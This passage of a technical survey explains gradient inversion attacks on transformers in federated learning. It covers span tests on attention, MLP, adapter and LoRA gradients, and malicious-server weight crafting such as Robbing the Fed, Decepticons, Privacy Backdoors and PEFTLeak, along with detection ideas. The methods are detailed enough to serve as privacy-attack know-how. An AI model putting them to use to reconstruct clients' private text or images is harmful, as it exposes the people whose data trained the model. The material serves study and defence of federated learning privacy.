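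Like *DAGER*, TIGER loses its signal when the number of tokens reaches d. SOMP's final stage doesn't have this limit, because it compares complete gradients. Kalikman and colleagues did not compare TIGER with SOMP.

### Vision transformers and position embeddings

Vision transformers cut a picture into patches, turn each patch into a vector and process the vectors like tokens. The span of the query gradient constrains the patch vectors too, but there is no list of possible patches to test against it. *APRIL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the position embeddings can provide the missing information.

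Let e_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to the vector x_i that enters the attention layer. This vector affects the loss through its query, key and value, so e_i is the sum of three terms:

e_i = W_Qᵀδ_i^Q + W_Kᵀδ_i^K + W_Vᵀδ_i^V

Multiplying both sides by x_iᵀ and adding up all the patches turns the error signals on the right into weight gradients:

EX = W_QᵀG_Q + W_KᵀG_K + W_VᵀG_V

The columns of E are the vectors e_i, and the rows of X are the patch vectors. The server knows everything on the right-hand side. If it also knows E, it can solve these linear equations for X, provided that there are no more patches than dimensions and the columns of E are independent.

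Many vision transformers learn a vector for each position and add it to the patch vector. Raising an entry of the position vector has the same effect as raising that entry of x_i, so the gradient of the position vector is e_i, and the client sends it with the other gradients. After solving for X, the attacker subtracts the position vectors and reverses the linear step that turned pixels into patch vectors.

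Lu and colleagues recovered pictures almost perfectly in this way. But the formula requires the position vectors to feed directly into attention, and the standard vision transformer has a normalisation step and a bypass connection in between. The formula also works only for a single picture, because the position gradients for a batch are sums over all the pictures, and solving the equations then gives a kind of average.

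The attack on the standard design uses gradient matching with an extra term that compares the direction of the position gradients. On small CIFAR-10 pictures, it averaged a structural similarity of 0.991, where 1 means identical images, and TAG averaged 0.965. On ImageNet photographs, both attacks failed for most practical purposes, scoring 0.099 and 0.062 respectively.

Model width also affects the exact method. With d = 768, the attack recovered the whole picture, and only a d of about half the number of patches gave solid protection. Lu and colleagues doubt that such a narrow model could be accurate. They recommend using fixed position embeddings or keeping the position gradients on the client's device. With this defence, gradient matching produced meaningless images whose gradients were almost the same as those of the real ones. The defence blocks the exact formula and weakened the matching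 attacks they tried, but the query gradient still reveals the span of the patch vectors.

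## MLP blocks: what their gradients contain

A transformer's MLP handles each token separately, so its two weight gradients have the same form as those of the attention projections:

G_up = Δ_up X and G_down = Δ_down H

Both X and H have one row per token. The rows of X are the normalised token vectors that enter the up-projection, and the rows of H are the activations that enter the down-projection.

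### More mixtures, but no more directions

GPT-2's up-projection has 3,072 neurons, so its gradient contains 3,072 mixtures of the token vectors, four times as many as the query gradient. But each mixture has only 768 entries, so at most 768 of them can be independent. The down-projection's gradient contains mixtures of much longer vectors, but only 768 of them. Both gradients therefore have a rank of at most 768, though they behave differently on either side of that limit:

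| | Up-projection | Down-projection |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors in the mixtures | Normalised token vectors | Activations inside the MLP |
| Length of each vector | 768 | 3,072 |
| Number of mixtures | 3,072 | 768 |
| Most independent mixtures | 768 | 768 |
| Share of a random vector's squared length inside the span of 391 tokens | 51% | 13% |
| Span test with 1,000 tokens | Wrong candidates can pass | True candidates can fail |

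With 391 tokens, the down-projection should give the stricter test, because a wrong candidate can fall outside the span in 2,681 dimensions instead of 377. Real activations are probably more alike than random vectors, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

With 1,000 tokens, the vectors entering the up-projection can fill the whole space, in which case every candidate passes. Even if the activations entering the down-projection are independent, the error signals can't be. The 768 mixtures then span only part of the space that the activations span, so even a true activation usually lies outside that part.

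The up-projection's extra neurons still help an attacker when the gradient is noisy, and in a ReLU network they make exclusive neurons more likely.

The MLP's inputs are harder to guess than those of the query, key and value projections, because even in the first block they contain the output of attention. An attacker can therefore test a token on its own only if the model is causal and the token is the first in the text. For later positions, the attacker has to test whole sentence prefixes, as *DAGER* does in the second block. In principle, the attacker could also use the first block's up-projection for that step.

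### Models without biases

Unlike GPT-2, LLaMA-type models have no biases in their MLP layers. They use SwiGLU, so each MLP has two parallel up-projections. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the gradients of these two layers together contain 22,016 mixtures of the token vectors, at most 4,096 of which can be linearly independent.

Without a bias gradient, the attacker loses the ratio and the affine constraint, but not the span.

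For a single token, the weight gradient gives the direction of the MLP's input vector and the normalisation step lets the server work out its length, so only the sign is unknown. LLaMA models divide each token vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiply each entry by a learned factor. The server knows these factors, and once it divides them out, the remaining vector must have a length of almost exactly √4,096 = 64. The down-projection's inputs have no fixed length, but an attacker who knows what entered the MLP can compute them.

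### Text from a single component

Li, Xu and Dras (2024), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, tested whether an attacker who sees only part of a gradient can still reconstruct text. Attackers can be limited to part of the gradient when clients freeze some layers as a defence or train one layer at a time to save bandwidth.

They used gradient matching, not the span. Their attack follows LAMP, but compares only the gradients of chosen components. The attacker is passive. The main tests used BERT base, with ten random batches from each of three datasets. One attention matrix has 0.54% of this model's parameters, one MLP matrix has 2.15% and a whole block has 6.47%. These are the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores for single sentences, using components of the first block:

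| Gradient used | CoLA | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model (LAMP) | 89.9 / 58.0 | 92.6 / 74.5 | 59.2 / 10.3 |
| Whole first block | 67.0 / 17.9 | 85.8 / 71.7 | 52.5 / 6.2 |
| Query | 79.9 / 26.6 | 84.3 / 58.0 | 53.4 / 7.3 |
| Key | 81.8 / 25.1 | 91.4 / 74.9 | 59.8 / 11.0 |
| Value | 66.9 / 13.1 | 74.7 / 43.6 | 49.4 / 6.5 |
| Attention output | 66.4 / 18.3 | 76.0 / 52.5 | 36.6 / 3.3 |
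| MLP up-projection | 59.2 / 15.9 | 68.1 / 42.5 | 41.8 / 7.8 |
| MLP down-projection | 71.7 / 18.0 | 83.9 / 64.8 | 46.2 / 5.1 |

The key gradient had the highest ROUGE-1 of any single component on all three datasets. The up-projection gradient had the lowest on two of them, although it contains four times as many numbers as the key gradient.

These scores measure how easily the search succeeds, not how much each component reveals. The first block's gradient includes the key gradient, yet the attack did better on all three datasets when it used the key gradient alone. Additional gradients can't remove information, so they must have made the search harder. The up-projection's low scores are therefore weak evidence that it is safer. On TinyBERT, a smaller model, the attack reached a ROUGE-1 of 97.8 on CoLA using only the up-projection's gradient, compared with 95.2 using the whole model's gradient.

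Components in the middle of the network gave better results than those in the first block. Using a whole block between the sixth and the ninth was about as good as using the full gradient, and some single attention matrices, such as the key projections in blocks 4 and 8, did about as well. When the attack used the seventh block's down-projection, it recovered "harriet alternated folk songs and pop songs together" as "pop harriet songs and folk songs alternate together him".

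All versions of the attack became less accurate with larger batches. With batches of four CoLA sentences, ROUGE-1 was 36.5 using the gradient of the first up-projection, 40.3 using that of the first down-projection and 50.3 using the full gradient. But freezing the embedding table, or any other single part of the model, doesn't make the remaining gradients safe to share.

### From a deep vector back to words

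An algebraic attack on an MLP layer deep in the network returns a vector that combines a token with its context. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied how well an attacker can turn such vectors back into text. They ran ten-token excerpts from web pages through GPT-2 small and gave the attacker the model's final vector for each position.

The attack recovers one token at a time. It replaces the unknown token with a vector and adjusts the vector until the model's output matches the target. It then tries the vocabulary tokens nearest to that vector and keeps the first that reproduces the target. If none does, it keeps the nearest one.

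With 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, the attack recovered 66.9% of 450 excerpts without error. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 excerpts. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the longer candidate list, but the extra steps also contributed. In a separate test with 2,000 steps and only 2,000 candidates, the attack recovered about 84%.

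SIPIT, an older method that tests a real token at every step, recovered all 100 excerpts used to compare it with the newer attack. It took 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate version of the newer attack took 30.6. SIPIT's developers also proved that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, two different texts never produce the same final vectors.

The newer attack failed mostly on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and commas. Their token vectors lie close to many others, so a small error leads to the wrong token. The attack recovered names, numbers and technical terms more reliably, and these are often the sensitive parts of a text. An attacker can tell when a reconstruction has failed because the recovered text does not reproduce the target vectors.

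In these experiments, the attacker had exact vectors, one per token and in the right order, whereas a gradient normally provides only mixtures of them. The results are therefore most relevant when an attacker has already separated the vectors. For a vector from an earlier MLP layer, the attacker would run the model only up to that layer and compare the vectors there.

### A server that chooses the weights

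In ordinary training, neurons that only one input activates become rare as batches grow. But a malicious server can choose weights that make different inputs activate different neurons, so that the gradient contains separate copies of the inputs. The server can separate more inputs when the layer has more neurons.

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) adds a linear layer and a ReLU that sort inputs into bins by a simple property, such as the average brightness of a picture. The server recovers an exact copy of a picture that is alone in its bin, or a mixture if two pictures share a bin. It needs a rough estimate of how the property varies across the data, but not the data itself.

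Suppose n inputs fall independently into k equally likely bins. The probability that a given input is alone in its bin is

(1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ e^(−n/k)

With as many bins as inputs, the server isolates about 37% of the inputs on average. This rises to 61% with twice as many bins as inputs and 90% with ten times as many. The number of neurons therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs to keep the success rate constant.

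Fowl and colleagues tested the attack with 128 bins on a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs. Between 66% and 80% of the reconstructions were identifiable, depending on the property used for sorting. Gradient matching on the unmodified network reached 6%.

Their own theory gives lower estimates than the formula above. It predicts that 156 bins would isolate just over half of 64 images, while the formula gives 67%. The estimates are lower because the theory treats every possible set of bin counts as equally likely. When images fall into bins independently, very uneven counts are much rarer than even ones.

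To recover one picture from each large batch, a server needs only two bins, one of them very narrow. In one test, this recovered a single photograph from a gradient averaged over 16,384 photographs. The formula suggests that a well-chosen bin would contain exactly one input in about 37% of batches, whatever the batch size.

### Using the MLP layers already in the model

The inserted layer changes the model's architecture, which a client may notice. Transformers already contain wide linear layers followed by an activation function. In *Decepticons*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) use these layers and change only the weights and biases. Their server can't alter the architecture or the client's software.

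GPT-2's 12 up-projections have 36,864 neurons in total, and the attack uses all of them as one set of bins. By the formula above, about 97% of 1,000 tokens would be alone in their bins. The rank limit no longer prevents recovery, because the attacker can read vectors that are separate in the gradient even if they are linearly dependent.

The MLP gradients supply the token vectors, which include information about position. The gradient of the embedding table reveals which tokens the client used and roughly how often, and altered attention weights mark all tokens from the same sequence. The attacker then reconstructs the text by matching each recovered vector to a position, a sequence and a token.

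Fowl and colleagues tested the attack on Wikipedia text, averaging the results over 100 simulated users. For single sequences of more than 1,000 tokens on GPT-2, it put over 90% of the tokens in the correct position. With combined updates from more than 100 users, each with a sequence of 32 tokens, it recovered almost all the tokens and placed more than half of them correctly. For one article of about 6,000 tokens, the accuracy was 84%. The formula gives 85% for the share of isolated tokens, although the final score also depends on the matching steps.

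The main experiments used ReLU, but results with GELU were similar after an adjustment to the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced accuracy for a 512-token sequence from 93% to 81% when the server couldn't disable it. Models without biases would need a different version of the attack, because this one uses the biases to set the boundaries between bins.

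Fowl and colleagues compare these text lengths with a published keyboard-prediction system, in which an average update covered 400 sentences of four words each, or about 1,600 words. This is well within the range they tested.

### The cost of an inserted layer

When a server adds its own layer, each neuron makes the model larger. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a neuron connected to the whole picture has 150,528 weights, so 128 neurons have about 19 million. The layer must be much larger under secure aggregation, where the server can read only the combined update from many clients. If 1,000 clients each used 64 photographs, two neurons per photograph would require about 19 billion weights, and each client would have to download and train a layer of that size.

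Zhao and colleagues (2023) address this growth in *The Resource Problem of Using Linear Layer Leakage Attack in Federated Learning*, arguing that earlier attacks wasted resources by treating the combined update as one huge batch. The combined update is a sum of separate client updates, so each client needs non-zero weights in only a small part of the layer. The total width still grows with the number of clients, but most of the weights each client receives are zeros, which take little space to send. This sparse design reduced the added model size by a factor of more than 300 compared with the best earlier attack, and the server still recovered 77% of the data from 1,000 clients.

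The server can also use fewer neurons if it spreads the attack over more rounds. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 2,048 records in a client's dataset with a first layer of only 1,000 neurons. The client computed its gradient on the full dataset in every round. After each round, the server stopped searching regions that were empty or contained a single record, and used the neurons to divide the remaining regions more finely.

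This attack also solves a problem with the earlier ones, in which the server can't directly tell whether it has recovered one record or a mixture of several. A person can often recognize a mixture of photographs, but a mixture of census records may look plausible.

The new test compares gradients from successive rounds, and the server changes the later weights between rounds. If a region contains one record, that record's contribution changes in length but not direction, whereas two records contribute in different proportions each round, which changes the direction of their sum. Diana and colleagues prove that the test is correct with probability 1 if the records in a region are linearly independent and some technical conditions hold.

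On US census data, the attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and confirmed them all in the twelfth, with no false reconstructions. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers needed 20 rounds, even with the best possible setting for the data. After four rounds, the earlier attack had nearly 1,000 correct records but also about 430 false ones, and the server couldn't tell them apart. The experiments used fully connected networks, and Diana and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

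### Recognising a known text

A malicious server may already have a text and want to know whether a client trained on it. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models* that the server can determine this with certainty using two trainable fully connected layers, provided that different texts produce different vectors and the client adds no noise. The server sets the weights so that one neuron is active only for that text. If the gradient of the neuron's bias isn't zero, the text was in the batch.

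For a target vector of d numbers, the attack needs 2d neurons in the first layer. GPT-2's up-projection has 4d, which is enough, but the attack also needs a ReLU after the second layer, and a standard MLP has no activation function there, after the down-projection. The theorem therefore applies more directly to layers that people add to a language model for fine-tuning.

Vu and colleagues tested this on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, GPT-1 and GPT-2 with batches of 40 texts. The attack was right every time, whether it used the vectors of a whole text or of a single token. When they added noise to the data, the accuracy of the single-token version fell to about 90% at a weak privacy setting (ε = 10) and to 57–60% at a stronger one (ε = 5), compared with 50% for guessing.

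Placing the attacked layers deeper in the model did not reliably protect the data. At the weak setting, the attack's accuracy fell from 93% in GPT-1's early layers to 88% in its late layers, but in RoBERTa it was highest in the middle layers.

### Weights from an untrusted source

An attacker can tamper with a model's weights without running the training. People often download a pretrained model from a public repository and fine-tune it on their own data. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows that the model's publisher can prepare the weights in a way that lets the publisher later reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples. The attack works on several kinds of model, including transformers.

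This is possible because fine-tuning adds a series of gradient steps to the original weights. If the prepared weights keep some examples separate, the weight changes can contain copies of those examples, even if nobody shares a gradient. Feng and Tramèr also found that prepared models make attacks on differentially private training much more effective. Developers who don't trust the model therefore can't justify a weak privacy guarantee by assuming that real attacks will fall well short of the theoretical worst case.

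### Whether clients would notice

A client can inspect the weights it receives for the visible traces that the published attacks leave. In both attacks by Fowl and colleagues, and in the one by Diana and colleagues, many neurons in a layer have the same weights and differ only in their biases. This gives the weight matrix a very low rank, which is easy to compute and would be unusual in a normally trained layer.

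*Robbing the Fed* and *Decepticons* both reject this check as a reliable defence, because an attacker could disguise the repetition and defenders would always be reacting to the last known attack. Running gradient matching to check for leaks wouldn't help much either. When Fowl and colleagues tried it on their modified network, it largely failed to recover data that their own method recovered exactly.

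The server can also send normal weights in almost every round and malicious ones only once, to a chosen group of clients. The next update overwrites the malicious weights, so a client that doesn't check every round may find no evidence afterwards. Verifying the architecture doesn't protect against an attack that changes only weights.

However, disguising the weights doesn't restore the model's normal behaviour. The attack in *Decepticons* disables most of the attention layers, so the model would probably predict text very badly. A client could measure the loss on its own data before sending an update, and refuse to send it if the loss had risen sharply since the previous round. This check wouldn't depend on recognising a particular pattern in the weights, but it would be less useful early in training, when the loss is high anyway. The client's software would also have to perform the check,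 and Diana and colleagues, for example, assume that clients use the weights they receive without verifying them.

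## Bottleneck adapters

The attacks on attention and MLP layers use the gradients of the transformer's own weights. To save memory and bandwidth, many clients freeze the pretrained model and train only small modules added to it, so they send the server only the gradients of these modules.

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) designed one such module, the bottleneck adapter, for language models. It has two linear layers, a down-projection to r numbers and an up-projection back to d, with an activation function between them. The adapter adds its input to the result, so it barely changes the model at the start of training, when its weights are near zero. Each transformer block gets two adapters, one after attention and one after the MLP. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, BERT large scored 80.0 on average with adapters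 and 80.4 when the whole model was trained. Training with adapters updated only 3.6% as many parameters, with an r of 8, 64 or 256 depending on the task.

### Why a small module seemed safe

An early experiment suggested that smaller updates also reveal less. In *FedPETuning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran the original gradient matching attack on 128 texts with RoBERTa base, an encoder similar to BERT, to compare full training with four methods that train only a small set of parameters: adapters, LoRA, prefix tuning (extra trainable vectors) and BitFit (biases only). With these methods, the precision of the recovered words was 40.7% lower on average. Zhang and colleagues concluded that training so few parameters effectively defends against reconstruction.

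But they tested only one attack, and gradient matching can fail even when the gradient determines the data. Adapters also leaked the most of the four methods. Zhang and colleagues speculated that adapters "remember" the input more easily because they encode it separately from the rest of the model.

### The down-projection is still a linear layer

The down-projection has r neurons, and its weight gradient has the usual form G = ΔX. For d = 768 and r = 64, the gradient contains 49,152 numbers, one twelfth as many as the gradient of a query projection in GPT-2. But each of its 64 rows has 768 entries and is a linear combination of the full vectors that entered the adapter. Freezing the rest of the model hides other gradients from the attacker but does not change this one.

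An attacker can therefore use the same span test on an adapter as on an attention projection, but the number of tokens must stay below r, which is lower than the limit of d for the query projection.

The error signals reach the down-projection through the up-projection's weights, so if those weights were all zero, the down-projection's gradient would be zero too. Houlsby and colleagues start with small random weights instead, so the first gradient is small but still has a usable span.

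### UTR: from a bag of words to sentences

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, built an attack on this principle for a passive server. They call it UTR, for "unordered-word-bag-based text reconstruction". It uses two adapters: one placed directly after the embedding layer, and one after the first transformer block. The attack has four steps:

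1. For each neuron in the first adapter's down-projection, divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient, and compute the span of these ratios.
2. Look up the vector of every word in the vocabulary and measure its distance from the span. Words below a threshold go into an unordered "word bag".
3. Build sentences one word at a time from the bag, discarding implausible combinations.
4. Run each candidate through the frozen model up to the second adapter, and test the resulting vector against the span of that adapter's gradient. Keep the candidates that fit best and continue extending them.

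In one example, the client's batch contained "The child was never deceived" and "Jason persuaded Medea that she should desert her family". For BERT, the first two steps produced a bag of 20 tokens, which included fragments of "deceived" and "Medea" and two markers that BERT adds to every text. The last two steps put both sentences back together.

The first two steps resemble the first-block test in *DAGER*, applied to a different layer. For GPT-2 and BERT, *DAGER* tests every token at every position, but UTR's pseudocode loops only over words.

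Each ratio is a weighted average of the inputs that activate the neuron, as in the earlier example with two inputs, although Chen and colleagues write it as a plain sum. The attack still works because a weighted average is also a linear combination of the inputs, which is all the span argument requires. The division is unnecessary because rescaling a row by a non-zero number doesn't change the span, and the pseudocode computes the span directly from the gradient.

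### Filters and the search for word order

The third step uses three filters to reduce the number of candidates that the attacker has to run through the model. One rejects a word that repeats the word before it, another applies more than 50 grammar rules, and a third uses a sentence-comparison model to reject combinations that make little sense.

Filters can also reject the client's real sentences. A strict grammar check would do this on CoLA, a test dataset that includes sentences linguists marked as ungrammatical. The repetition filter is stricter in the pseudocode than in the text. In the pseudocode, it excludes any word already in the sentence, which would rule out every sentence that uses "the" twice. The near-perfect scores on CoLA suggest that the filters were looser in practice.

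It is also unclear how the search works for BERT. The pseudocode tests every unfinished sentence against the second adapter's span. This is sound for a causal model such as GPT-2, but in BERT the correct beginning of a sentence would normally fail the test until the sentence was complete. Chen and colleagues say they reconstruct BERT's full text in a single step, but they don't explain how they keep the number of full-sentence candidates manageable.

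### At most r independent tokens

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on what the span can reveal: at most r linearly independent token vectors can lie in it. The proof takes two lines:

- The down-projection has r neurons and therefore gives r ratios, so their span has at most r dimensions.
- A space with at most r dimensions contains at most r linearly independent vectors.

As for any weight gradient, n and d also limit the rank, so the full bound is the smallest of r, n and d.

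The paper restates the result as a limit on the number of tokens. This is slightly too strong, because repeated tokens can share a vector, and a span of r dimensions can contain more than r different vectors if some are combinations of others. The theorem also covers only the span test, so it doesn't rule out other attacks on the same gradient.

If a batch contains more than r tokens, there is no guarantee that r of them can still be recovered. With 100 independent inputs and 64 neurons, the gradient's rows span only 64 of the inputs' 100 dimensions. In general, none of the inputs lies exactly in that smaller space unless a neuron happens to respond to only one of them. Recovery should therefore drop sharply soon after the number of independent inputs exceeds r.

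### Results for BERT, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B

In the main experiments, r was half the length of the token vector, or 640 for GPT-2 Large. The paper gives 2,048 for Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model with 7 billion parameters. To fit the experiments on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, Chen and colleagues used only the first two transformer blocks of each model. Removing the later blocks doesn't change the inputs to the two attacked adapters, but it means the error signals came from a truncated model.

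For batches of one to eight texts, UTR scored 100 on both ROUGE measures for BERT and Qwen on all three datasets. On GPT-2 Large, the lowest ROUGE-1 was 99.83 and the lowest ROUGE-2 was 99. Chen and colleagues tested larger batches only on GPT-2 Large and Qwen. The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, with a word count estimated from the average text lengths in the paper:

| Dataset | Batch | Estimated words | GPT-2 Large, r = 640 | Qwen2.5-7B, r = 2,048 |
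|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 16 | 123 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| | 32 | 246 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| | 64 | 493 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| | 128 | 986 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| SST-2 | 16 | 306 | 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 |
| | 32 | 612 | 100 / 99.7 | 100 / 100 |
| | 64 | 1,225 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| | 128 | 2,450 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 16 | 336 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
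| | 32 | 672 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| | 64 | 1,343 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| | 128 | 2,687 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |

On both film-review datasets, the score for GPT-2 Large drops from 100 to zero as the batch grows from 32 to 64 texts and the estimated word count rises well past 640. The inner width explains this drop better than Chen and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-2's one-directional attention makes long texts in large batches harder to recover. Qwen2.5 also uses one-directional attention, although the paper lists it as bidirectional, and its scores didn't drop.

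Other results in the table don't fit the theorem. GPT-2 Large has a perfect score on CoLA batches of 128, which contain about 986 words, far more than its limit of 640. Repeated words at the same position reduce the number of independent vectors, but probably not by enough, because CoLA batches of the same size filled all 768 dimensions of the smaller GPT-2 in *DAGER*. The two largest film-review batches for Qwen also exceed its limit of 2,048. Qwen adds position information inside attention, so each distinct word counts only once at the first adapter. At the second adapter, copies of a word have different contexts and usually count separately, so the span should miss most of the true vectors. Perhaps the tested batches were shorter than average, or the thresholds were loose enough to accept vectors outside the span. Until someone explains these scores, the results for smaller batches are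 more reliable evidence.

The adapters were also wider than usual. With r = 64, eight average CoLA sentences or three Rotten Tomatoes sentences would bring the attack close to its limit, and Chen and colleagues recovered fewer sentences when they tested smaller adapters. Replacing ReLU with GELU lowered reconstruction by about 15%. The span argument doesn't depend on the activation function, so this drop may come from the numerical thresholds rather than from missing information.

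### How UTR compares with older attacks

The paper reports large improvements over LAMP and *DAGER*, but its comparison has several errors. The LAMP scores for BERT and GPT-2 appear to be swapped. For single CoLA sentences, for example, Chen and colleagues give LAMP a ROUGE-1 of 73.3 on BERT and 89.6 on GPT-2, while *DAGER* reports 89.6 on BERT and 73.3 on GPT-2. The same swap occurs for all three datasets and all four batch sizes.

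These LAMP scores come from experiments that trained the whole model. The *DAGER* scores for BERT apparently do too, since they match those in the original paper to the decimal. For BERT, the table therefore compares UTR on adapter gradients with older attacks on full gradients.

Chen and colleagues also say that they wrote their own version of *DAGER* from its description because it has no public code, but the original paper links to a public implementation in its introduction. Their version scored only 20.4 on GPT-2 Large for batches of eight Rotten Tomatoes sentences, while the original paper reports 100 for the same model and dataset with batches of 16.

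*DAGER* scored zero on Qwen because it tests the gradients of the attention layers, which are frozen and so have none. The attack can't run unchanged on adapters, but its span test can be applied to them, and UTR depends on much the same test.

Chen and colleagues also compare running times with FILM, an earlier attack on language models. For batches of 64 CoLA sentences on GPT-2, UTR took 15 minutes and FILM about 15 hours. For batches of 128 Rotten Tomatoes sentences, UTR took 6,125 seconds and FILM about 26,000, but UTR scored zero in that setting on GPT-2 Large.

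### Where the adapter has to sit

UTR builds its word bag from an adapter placed directly after the embedding layer, where each vector still represents a single token. In the standard design of Houlsby and colleagues, the first adapter comes after the first attention layer, so its input vectors already contain context from other tokens.

If the model is causal, an attacker could still work from left to right without a word bag, testing the whole vocabulary after each sentence beginning that has survived so far. With GPT-2's vocabulary and 32 sentences, that would take about 1.6 million tests per position. An attacker can't use this left-to-right search on an encoder.

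Chen and colleagues cite *MAD-X* (Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues, 2020), a framework for adapting multilingual models to new languages and tasks, as an example of an adapter after the embedding layer. *MAD-X* does put an adapter there, but that adapter has a different structure. It splits each token vector into two halves and uses a small bottleneck module on one half to adjust the other, then does the same in reverse. An attacker would have to test half-vectors, which seems possible because the server knows all the weights.

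A greater obstacle is that the embedding adapter is frozen during task training. Pfeiffer and colleagues first train it on unlabelled text in a given language, together with other language adapters. When a client later trains on a task such as recognising names, only the task adapters change, so the server receives no gradient from the embedding adapter. In this framework, UTR's first stage is therefore relevant only to clients who train the language adapters. For token vectors of 768 numbers, the language adapters are also much wider, with an r of 384 compared with 48 for the task adapters.

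### PEFTLeak: preparing the frozen model

A passive attacker can't add up the limits of several adapters. In an ordinary model, each adapter receives different vectors because the layers in between change them. If a batch has more than r independent inputs at every adapter, the span of each adapter's gradient misses most of that adapter's inputs.

A malicious server can avoid this by making all the adapters receive the same vectors. Sami, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, use this idea in PEFTLeak, an attack on vision transformers. The server prepares the frozen model once, before training, and can change the adapters in every round. It doesn't alter the architecture. The attack works as follows:

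1. The server sets the frozen layers to pass each patch vector on almost unchanged. Large random position vectors make each patch attend only to itself. In the MLP, a large bias moves all values into a range where GELU leaves them almost as they are, and a second bias removes the shift.
2. It assigns several adapters to each position in the image. All the neurons in these adapters' down-projections have the same weights, which equal that position's vector. Their biases block patches from other positions.
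3. The biases also set a series of rising thresholds, which sort the patches into bins as in *Robbing the Fed*. A neuron is active for a patch if a score computed from the patch's content exceeds the neuron's threshold.
4. When the gradients arrive, the server subtracts those of neighbouring neurons. Patches that activated both neurons cancel out, which leaves only patches with scores between the two thresholds. If there is exactly one, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients gives its vector.
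5. The server subtracts the position vector and converts the result back to pixels. A tag that the first attention layer adds to all patches of the same image lets the server put the image together.

An adapter with r neurons has r − 1 intervals between thresholds, so it can reveal at most r − 1 patches. Other adapters assigned to the same position cover other intervals. The attacker receives no gradients for the frozen layers, but the attack depends on those layers to carry the patches intact from one adapter to the next.

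The up-projections must contribute almost nothing, or they would distort the patches before they reach later adapters. But if all their weights were zero, the down-projections would have no gradient. The server therefore leaves a few weights non-zero, at around 10⁻⁶.

### Image results

Sami and colleagues tested the attack on a vision transformer with 12 blocks, token vectors of 768 numbers and r = 64. It recovered 110 of the 128 patches (86%) from a batch of 32 CIFAR-100 pictures, each divided into four patches. With a batch of 128 pictures, it recovered up to 72.6% of the patches.

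These rates are close to those predicted by the earlier formula for bins. Five adapters per position give 315 intervals, so about 90% of the patches would be alone in their interval with 32 pictures, and about 67% with 128.

The attack also worked on larger pictures, recovering about 81% of the patches in a batch of 32 Tiny-ImageNet pictures. On ImageNet photographs with 196 patches each, it recovered 90% of the patches for batches of eight, 73% for batches of 32 and 63% for batches of 64. The recovered patches were close to the originals, with an average LPIPS between 0.08 and 0.12 on the three datasets with smaller pictures, but these averages exclude the patches that the attack did not recover. Gradient matching on the adapter gradients produced no recognisable pictures.

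Recovery was worse with fewer adapters or a smaller r, but the server can make up for this over several rounds if the client trains on the same images again. The server changed the thresholds each round so that the same few neurons covered new intervals. With r = 8, one round revealed a single patch of the example image, and five rounds revealed all of it.

### What PEFTLeak assumes

The server must control both the pretrained model and the adapters, and the client must use them without checking them. The server also needs public images similar to the client's to estimate how the patch scores vary. It can recover every pixel only if the token vector has at least as many numbers as a patch. The main test model just meets this condition, since its token vectors and its colour patches of 16 by 16 pixels both contain 768 numbers. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels and token vectors of the same size,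 the server can recover only a coarser version of the image.

Clients could notice the identical rows in the adapters' weights, though the server could hide them among ordinary rows. The large position vectors are harder to disguise. The attack recovered 86% of patches when the vectors' standard deviation was 10, 52% when it was 3, and 12% when it was 1. Clients could also notice the model's poor accuracy, which results from the frozen layers only copying their inputs.

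The attack also needs an activation function directly after the trainable layer to keep the patches separate. Bottleneck adapters have one, but LoRA modules typically don't, so *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) presents a separate attack for LoRA.

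## Low-rank updates (LoRA)

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also leaves the pretrained model frozen, but it adjusts an existing linear layer instead of inserting a new module with its own activation function. If the layer's pretrained weights are W₀, LoRA adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

y = (W₀ + BA)x

A has r rows and d columns, and B has m rows and r columns. Many versions multiply BA by a fixed constant, which only rescales the gradients. For a query projection in GPT-2 with r = 8, A and B together have 12,288 entries, about 2% of the 589,824 weights in W₀.

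### The gradients of A and B

A turns the input x into the r numbers Ax, and B turns those into m numbers that add to the layer's output. The error signal at B's output is therefore δ, as for the layer as a whole, and B's gradient has the usual form:

G_B = δ(Ax)ᵀ

To reach A, the error signal passes back through B and becomes Bᵀδ, so

G_A = (Bᵀδ)xᵀ

With n inputs, both gradients are sums of such terms. In the earlier notation, G_B = ΔXAᵀ and G_A = BᵀΔX, where ΔX is the full weight gradient G that the client would have sent if it had trained W₀. The client thus sends two compressed copies of G, and the server knows A and B because it distributes them.

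| | Gradient of A | Gradient of B |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the full gradient | BᵀG | GAᵀ |
| Vectors in the mixtures | Full inputs, d numbers each | Projected inputs, r numbers each |
| Number of mixtures | r | m |
| Value when B is zero | Zero | Usually not zero |
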